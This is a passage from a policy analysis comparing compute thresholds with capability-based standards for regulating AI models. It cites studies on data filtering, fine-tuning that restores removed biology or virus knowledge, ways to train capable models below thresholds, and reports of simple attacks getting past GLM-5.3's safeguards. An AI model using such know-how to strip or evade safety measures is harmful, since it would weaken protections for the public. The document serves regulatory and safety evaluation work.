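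### Equal compute, different knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied in *Deep Ignorance* whether a developer could keep weapons-related biology out of a model that anyone can download and retrain. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the same architecture and 550 billion training tokens. Each took about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP by their count, so any threshold based on parameters or compute would treat these models the same.

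The models differed only in their training data. The researchers used a language model to list specialist terms from 24,453 scientific papers. Their strict filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. A milder version used a classifier to recheck the suspect documents from the final stage and restored about half of them. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

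The usual test of this knowledge, WMDP-Bio, asks four-option questions about biology that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a good score may only reflect exam technique. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two harder versions. One has the 868 questions left after removing those that three other models could guess from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and shows the model each option separately, counting the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

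| Training data | Options shown together | Options shown separately | Four general tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Milder filter in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The strictly filtered model did no better than guessing when it saw the options separately, and it lost almost nothing on the general tests.

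The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the parameters) on 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose knowledge they had suppressed after training. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text undid the suppression, but it didn't raise the filtered models' scores.

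This is the best available counterexample to the claim that every capability standard reduces to size and compute. If that claim were true, any two models with the same size and compute would fall on the same side of the law's training budget. Suppose a law sets a pass mark of 35% on the version with separate options. The unfiltered model passes with no further training, but the strictly filtered model would need more training to pass. A law with a small enough training budget would therefore cover the unfiltered model and exempt the filtered one.

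A law that sets no limit on further training covers both models, because they have the same design and size. The experiment therefore supports capability standards that limit further training, but not the broadest standard, which has no such limit.

### How much the filter achieved

The fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* happens to use 300 million tokens, the same as the budget in the imaginary statute. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the result as the amount of training that restores the lost performance, and estimate that one such run costs about $50.

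That price doesn't include data. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be a bigger obstacle than compute. If they are right, a budget that counts only FLOP omits most of an attacker's costs.

The filtered models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. A regulator that allows search tools during testing might therefore find little difference between the filtered and unfiltered models. But somebody who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model may not add much.

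Filtering seems to work best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It has worked less well against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. Hacking probably falls in between, because it draws on ordinary programming skill that no developer would want to remove.

The main result is also disputed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, found that the filtered model's measured advantage can disappear or reverse, depending on how the tester sets up the comparison. An experiment shows only how much training particular methods need, and other methods may need less. But before any further training, only the unfiltered model passes, so a training budget of zero still separates the two. It remains uncertain how large the budget can get before both models pass.

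### How far apart equal models can be

Other experiments have used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical words and phrases from the training text instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one thirtieth. A regulator who judged the filtered model's medical knowledge by its training compute would overestimate the relevant compute by a factor of 7,000.

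Even a gap that large can take little training to close. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model must train on before it predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. They compared ordinary filtering alone with filtering plus a standard unlearning method after training, and with filtering plus suppression during training. For suppression, they took one step after every 50 ordinary steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

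| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2.09 million |

In the bottom row, models with the same number of parameters and nearly the same compute differ by a factor of 20 in the further training they need. A budget of one million tokens would be enough for some of them but not others. But even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's original training.

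These counts are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because predicting medical papers is easier than answering exam questions. How much training a model needs to reach a capability depends on how the law defines success as well as on the model, so a statute that sets a training budget also needs to name a test and a pass mark.

Developers can also design a model so that individual capabilities can be removed, which a measure of its compute would not show. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small removable modules to a network and trained it to store what it learned about each sensitive subject in a separate module. Their main model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language. Removing a module removes most of the model's knowledge of that subject.

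A single training run with four modules can produce 16 versions of the model, from one with every module to one with none. All 16 have the same training compute. After fine-tuning on about half a million tokens, the reduced versions had recovered about as little of the missing knowledge as models trained separately on filtered data. The researchers expect that more data or compute would restore some of it.

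### Biological models with viruses left out

Developers of biological models already filter training data as a safeguard. These models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of text, and developers often publish their parameters. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Each model trained for the same number of steps on about 315 billion tokens. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins and about as good at predicting other proteins, and the gap on viral proteins grew with model size.

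Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, the slowest measure to recover took between 1.4 × 10^19 and 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or $47 to $79 of computing, which is less than half a percent of the original training compute. A budget of $40 for further training would therefore distinguish this model from the unfiltered version on that measure, but a budget of $80 would not.

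Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, and they measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. They found that larger models needed a larger share of their original training to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford found that the share fell with size. A regulator therefore can't yet use a single percentage to predict how much retraining would undo a filter.

Earlier studies tested Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers kept viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, partly restored the missing ability by fine-tuning the version with 7 billion parameters. It scored 0.59 on one prediction task, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations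 on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that some performance came back after less than an hour of training on one chip, but much longer training achieved little on other tests. They also found useful information about viruses in the model before any fine-tuning.

Neither study had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so neither could measure how much capability the filter had removed. The protein experiments are better evidence because they included such a comparison, although their models were smaller.

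### Capable models below the threshold

In all these pairs, compute overstates the filtered model's capability. It can also understate a model's capability, which is worse for safety. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four ways to get a strong model while staying below a compute threshold. One is to fine-tune an existing model heavily, if the law doesn't count that compute. Another is to enlarge a trained model instead of training a larger one from scratch, which they estimate saves 20% to 76% of the compute.

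The other two methods can reduce training compute much more. A developer that distills or otherwise reuses an existing model may need only about a tenth of the compute. It could train a large model above the threshold, never release it, and sell a smaller one trained on its answers. The remaining method is to use more inference compute, which is compute used when the model is running, for example on longer reasoning or more attempts. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual can often replace a hundredfold increase in training compute.

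If that estimate held for the example model, then on some tasks it could match a model trained with 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP. That figure is above the thresholds in both the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, but the example model's own training compute would still be 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Ansari points out that the American and European thresholds ignored inference, and argues that a law based only on training misses a growing source of capability.

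Pistillo and Villalobos propose to repair compute thresholds, not replace them. They would cover a distilled model whenever the model it learned from exceeds the threshold, for example. They would also count fine-tuning once it passes 15% of the original compute. That figure comes from a scaling law in which loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. To reduce the loss by 2%, about the smallest change they could distinguish from noise, compute has to rise by a factor of

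0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%, which they round up. This is a reasonable way to detect a general improvement, but it would miss a narrow one. The whole fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% of the original tokens, so it was some 270 times too small to count.

A compute threshold can also miss narrow scientific models. Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, according to *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026). For its largest version, with 40 billion parameters, the usual formula for training compute gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold. The largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained took about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1/1,700 of the threshold. Size is an unreliable guide to capability here too, since a tool built for a single task scored 0.8 on it, while the fine-tuned Evo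 2 scored 0.59.

The compute needed for a capability also falls as developers find better architectures and training methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this compute halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. At the ends of the range, the same drop would take about a year and a half or nearly four years. More models with that capability can therefore fall below a fixed threshold over time, unless the threshold is lowered too.

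### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds know about these problems. Heim and Koessler, for example, recommend using compute only to decide which models to examine more closely. Tests and other evidence would then determine what the developer has to do. Regulators need some filter of this kind because nobody could test every model. Pistillo and Villalobos noted that at the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP, while Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

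Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. In Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that risk depends heavily on how people use a model. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, says that a threshold encourages developers to keep models just below it without making them any less dangerous.

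Hooker's criticism is strongest for models that fall below the threshold. If a model above it lacks dangerous knowledge because its developer filtered the training data, testing can show this, and the only harm is an unnecessary test. But nobody tests a distilled or specialised model that falls below the threshold, even if it is dangerous. Describing compute as a first filter justifies the unnecessary tests, but it doesn't address the dangerous models that the filter misses.

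Regulators can reduce the number of models that a compute threshold misses by adding rules, such as a lower threshold for models trained on biological data or a power to designate individual models. The widest capability standard would also cover the missed models, but only by covering every other model of the same size, including most of the harmless ones on Hugging Face. The regulator would then need another filter to choose which models to examine, and compute would be an obvious candidate.

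### The three tests compared

The table applies each test to the kinds of model discussed above. In the first two rows, the capability is the weapons-related biology that O'Brien and colleagues tested, with a pass mark of 35%. In the third row, it is predicting viral proteins, and in the last three, the hacking skill in the imaginary statute. The third column assumes that some network of the model's size could have the capability in that row.

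| Model | Compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Possible capability, unlimited training | Capability within a stated budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion parameters, unfiltered data | Not covered | Covered | Covered without further training |
| The same design, with weapons-related biology left out | Not covered | Covered | Not covered if the budget is small |
| Protein model with 3 billion parameters, viruses left out | Not covered | Covered | Covered once the budget reaches about $80 |
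| Small model distilled from a skilled hacker | Usually not covered | Covered | Covered if it learned the skill |
| Example model, allowed far more inference than usual | Not covered | Covered | Depends on how much inference the budget allows |
| Very large model trained only on recipes | Covered | Covered | Not covered unless the budget pays for extensive retraining |

Data filtering, removable modules and suppression during training all change how much work a capability takes, but the standard with no limit on that work gives the same answer in every row. It would exempt a model too small to hold the skill, and so would a parameter count.

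When the standard sets a budget for eliciting a capability, the answers vary with what a model learned and how its developer built it. A budgeted standard therefore adds information that a parameter count or compute threshold cannot provide, because it no longer counts merely possible capabilities. To apply it, somebody has to choose a test and a pass mark, decide how much money, data and skill to allow, and then try to get the model to pass. This is the procedure for finding out whether a capability is reasonably elicitable.

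The budget will also need regular revision. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes data filtering as slowing or deterring attackers without stopping them, and notes that undoing it has historically taken time and skill. AI agents can now do much of the programming involved. If the budget allows for a month of an expert's work, a beginner with a good agent may soon be able to do that work in a weekend, even if the FLOP and the filtered model stay the same.

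## Narrow uses the standard might keep

A legislature that gives up merely possible capability as its main test could plausibly keep it for any of six narrower purposes. For each, the relevant questions are what decision depends on the answer, who has to prove what, and whether a compute or parameter threshold would work as well. Only the first two, a trigger for testing and an exemption for very small models, can work without a limit on effort.

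### Triggers and exemptions with no limit on effort

Used as a trigger, the standard would require a developer to test or report any model that further training could make dangerous. The developer would not break the law merely because a capability was possible, and would not have to prove that the model lacked it. A false alarm would lead to one unnecessary test.

The difficulty is that almost every large model would set off the trigger, so the regulator would still need a first filter such as training compute. Heim and Koessler would let a compute threshold trigger precautions as well as tests, as long as regulators could later remove any precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. (The EU's rebuttable presumption works in a similar way.)

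A compute threshold therefore does this job better, with one exception. If someone shows that a cheap fine-tune makes a small model dangerous, a regulator would want the power to demand tests of that model even though it is below the threshold. A clause about possible capability would provide this power, but so would a clause that let the regulator demand tests of any model.

The second use is a safe harbour that exempts models too small to hold a capability however anyone trains them. The standard sets no limit on training, which is useful here because a proof that a model can't store the capability applies to every training method. The developer bears the burden of proof but only has to count parameters.

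This makes the safe harbour, in effect, a parameter threshold, which would be hard to set. A threshold set at the proven storage limits would exempt almost no language model in use, and any higher threshold would need to be lowered as developers fitted more skill into fewer parameters.

### A margin for later techniques

A regulator could also use possible capability to set a safety margin. It would forecast how much later techniques might raise a model's score, and clear only models that scored below the threshold by more than that amount.

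Two models from the Chinese company Z.ai show why a margin is useful and why it is hard to set. The company released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. Both use the same base model, with 700 billion parameters, and Z.ai attributes all the improvement to further training after pre-training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. These are some of the company's own scores, as Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports them:

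| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding software flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 (working on a command line) | 4.6 | 28.3 |

Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

A parameter count doesn't distinguish these two models. A regulator using a pass mark of 50 on ExploitBench and a margin of 20 points would have cleared GLM-5.2 in June, but by August Z.ai had taken the same base model past the mark. A margin of 26 points would have been enough to prevent the clearance. But the CyberGym score rose by only 7 points, so a regulator that based its margin on that test would have made it far too small. Even Z.ai, which had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks, wrote in its model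 description that these abilities had developed faster than it expected.

Barnett and Thiergart raise a more general objection to safety margins. A margin gives warning only if weaker, related abilities appear well before the dangerous one. If one improvement in training or tools produces both at once, the model can go from comfortably safe to dangerous between two tests.

The regulator should bear the burden of justifying the forecast, since a developer can't prove that no future technique will exceed it. The forecast also needs an end date, which limits how much future effort it counts. For example, Greenblatt suggested that SB 1047 count only methods that people would develop within two years. Without an end date, the safety margin would turn back into a parameter threshold.

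### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can retest it every few months and withdraw it if the forecast was wrong. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once its parameters have been published for anyone to download. The best time to apply a demanding test of what others could turn such a model into is therefore just before publication.

OpenAI carried out such a test on gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers fine-tuned the larger version to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure compute budget in US dollars, but who could not train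 a comparable model from scratch.

Without the last assumption, the test would reveal more about the model's size than about what OpenAI had put into it. At the illustrative price of $3 per chip hour, the example model's entire training would cost a little over $10 million, so a seven-figure budget could pay for anything from about a tenth of it to nearly all of it.

The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. For biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. The researchers also compared the fine-tuned model's biology scores with those of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

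In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On most of OpenAI's tests, some open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released version of gpt-oss.

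In cybersecurity, the fine-tuning made little difference. The score on professional-level hacking challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and the model stayed below o3. In simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them at least once.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either area. OpenAI released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase the biological capability already available.

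This is good evidence that an attacker with those resources and the methods of mid-2025 would not have got gpt-oss to the High level, but it doesn't show what an attacker could do with more money, better data or the methods of 2027, when the parameters will still be available. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed the model's maximum capability, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those.

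Putting the burden of proof on the developer is reasonable here, since the developer decides when to publish and has the best opportunity to test the model first. But the developer should have to prove only that it made a serious attempt, within a stated budget, and failed. A compute threshold could determine which models need such a test but couldn't predict the result, as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 illustrate.

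### Checks before publication in 2026

Some later proposals would make tests like OpenAI's standard practice. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open-weight release. The framework, which the Beijing organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, also recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

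People who might misuse a model can be divided into four kinds, from ordinary users to groups with resources comparable to the developer's. The standard's training budget can't match only a typical user's resources, because a well-resourced group can modify the model once and republish it, and ordinary users then only have to download it. This is the best argument for a very large budget, but it doesn't justify an unlimited one, because a group able to train a dangerous model from scratch has little need for anyone else's.

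Money alone is a poor description of an attacker. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that, before testing, developers specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and facilities, money, and time. Writing these down in advance would stop a developer from choosing a convenient attacker after seeing the results, but it wouldn't always produce a clear answer. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

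The developers of Apertus 1.5, a Swiss open-weight model, used a smaller budget. They tested versions with the refusals removed, and gave early access to a security company and two government laboratories (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). A report on the developers' own tests then informed the decision on whether to release the model. The paper describes these tests as confirming "the absence of dangerous capabilities", which is too strong, because removing refusals reveals what a model can already do but not what a modest amount of further training could add.

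A check also has to be able to stop the release. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it delayed publishing the parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who believed that no Chinese lab had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before. But Z.ai had fixed the delay's length before finishing the tests, and it published the parameters on 28 August.

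A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. They judged that the release had significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, while also helping defenders. Tse and colleagues present the same release as an example of careful staged access. Both groups have an interest in the matter, since the first works for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, and some of the second work for Z.ai. But if two weeks of hardening left safeguards this weak, the delay did little to prevent misuse.

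Such a check matters most for open-weight models. The US government's voluntary testing framework currently exempts them, although officials told companies in August that they were considering including them, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. The unpublished text also says that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

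### Whether a model makes a capability easier to acquire

Foster's proposal in the debate over SB 1047 was a duty not to make hazardous capabilities "significantly easier to acquire". This can be written in terms of cost. Let c₀ be the cost of the cheapest existing way to get a capability, and c(M) the cost of getting it by modifying the new model, M. Once the developer releases M, people can choose whichever is cheaper:

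saving = 1 − min(c₀, c(M)) / c₀

Suppose the cheapest existing way to get a model that passes the hacking test costs $400,000, including compute, data and labour, and that the law counts a saving of half or more as significant. The table applies this rule to four models with the same number of parameters. All the costs are invented.

| New model | Cost of making it pass | Cheapest way after its release | Saving | Result |
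|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank network with random parameters | $12 million | $400,000 | 0% | Cleared |
| Model trained only on recipes | $9 million | $400,000 | 0% | Cleared |
| Model similar to existing ones | $350,000 | $350,000 | 12.5% | Cleared |
| Model that needs one small addition | $5,000 | $5,000 | 98.75% | Caught |

Under the widest standard, all four models have the capability. The marginal test excludes the blank network because nobody would spend $12 million modifying it when $400,000 buys the same result. It includes the last model because its developer has already done nearly all the work. A compute threshold would also exclude the blank network, but it couldn't distinguish among the other three if they had used the same amount of compute.

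Foster's wording doesn't mention a training budget, but the cost of the best existing alternative serves as one. A modification of the new model that costs more than $400,000 doesn't affect the result, even if it is certain to work.

The test can also divide the burden of proof fairly, because each side has to prove only that some method works. The regulator can show that the last model is a problem by making it pass for $5,000. The regulator can't prove that nobody had a cheaper way before, but the developer can answer by demonstrating one.

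### When the alternatives keep improving

One objection is that c₀ falls whenever somebody releases a better model. If each new release cuts the cost by 45%, none reaches the 50% cut that counts as significant. After seven releases the cost has fallen from $400,000 to about $6,100, almost as low as the last model in the table would have brought it in one step. Tse and colleagues warn of this kind of accumulation. So do Wallace and colleagues, who recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well as the increase.

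The comparison can go out of date within weeks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI later found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, and by September considered GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model in that area.

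Closed models complicate the comparison further because they are alternatives only for people who can get past their safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models it tested were 4 to 7 months behind the closed leaders, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3. If attackers could use the closed leaders freely, an open-weight release several months behind them would add little. But Fasano and colleagues found that the simple attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. If that is typical, regulators should give closed models much less weight in the comparison.

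One remedy for gradual accumulation is a minimum cost that no release may undercut. A minimum of $50,000 would block the fourth release in the series of 45% cuts, which would lower the cost to about $37,000. But this minimum is a training budget of $50,000, so the legal test would again be for reasonably elicitable capability.

The minimum also stops being useful if a developer outside the law's reach releases a model that needs only $5,000 of work. Blocking a similar model afterwards would deprive legitimate users of it and do little to hinder attackers. In that case the marginal test should follow the falling cost, because the capability has become easier to get. A sensible law would apply both tests and let the regulator suspend the minimum for a capability that is already cheaply available.

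### Reporting the cost at several budgets

The sixth use is a duty to report. The developer would estimate the cost of bringing its model to each listed capability and publish the model's scores at several budgets. For the example model, the report might show a score of 12 with no further training, 41 after a $200 run and 63 after $100,000 of work. (The last figure is invented.) A second model with the same size and training compute might score 12, 14 and 17. If the pass mark were 50, a regulator would learn much more from these figures than from the compute the two models share.

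The scores themselves would have no legal consequences, so the developer would have nothing to disprove. It would only have to report accurately what it tried, what it spent and what happened. A compute threshold could still determine which developers had to report.

AISI already presents some results this way, although its budgets cover running models, not retraining them. On short cyber tasks, it gave each model five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each. For a simulated attack on a company network, it plotted each model's progress against the number of tokens used, up to 100 million. A full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Such a graph shows whether a model was still improving when the budget ran out, which a single score can't show.

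The reported costs would tend to be too high, since another team might find a cheaper method. A developer that made little effort to find one would report especially high costs and make its model look safer than it is, so outside testers would have to repeat some of the work. Outside testers can also underestimate a model, as AISI thinks its own set-up slightly did with the open-weight models. Some details should go only to the regulator, because a precise account of the cheapest method would help attackers. OpenAI published its gpt-oss results with only a general description of how it got them.

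Each estimate would need a date and regular updates as methods improved. A developer can update the estimate while it still offers the model, but people may keep using an open-weight model long after its developer has lost interest or closed down. A public body would then have to take over the testing, at least for models that many people still download.
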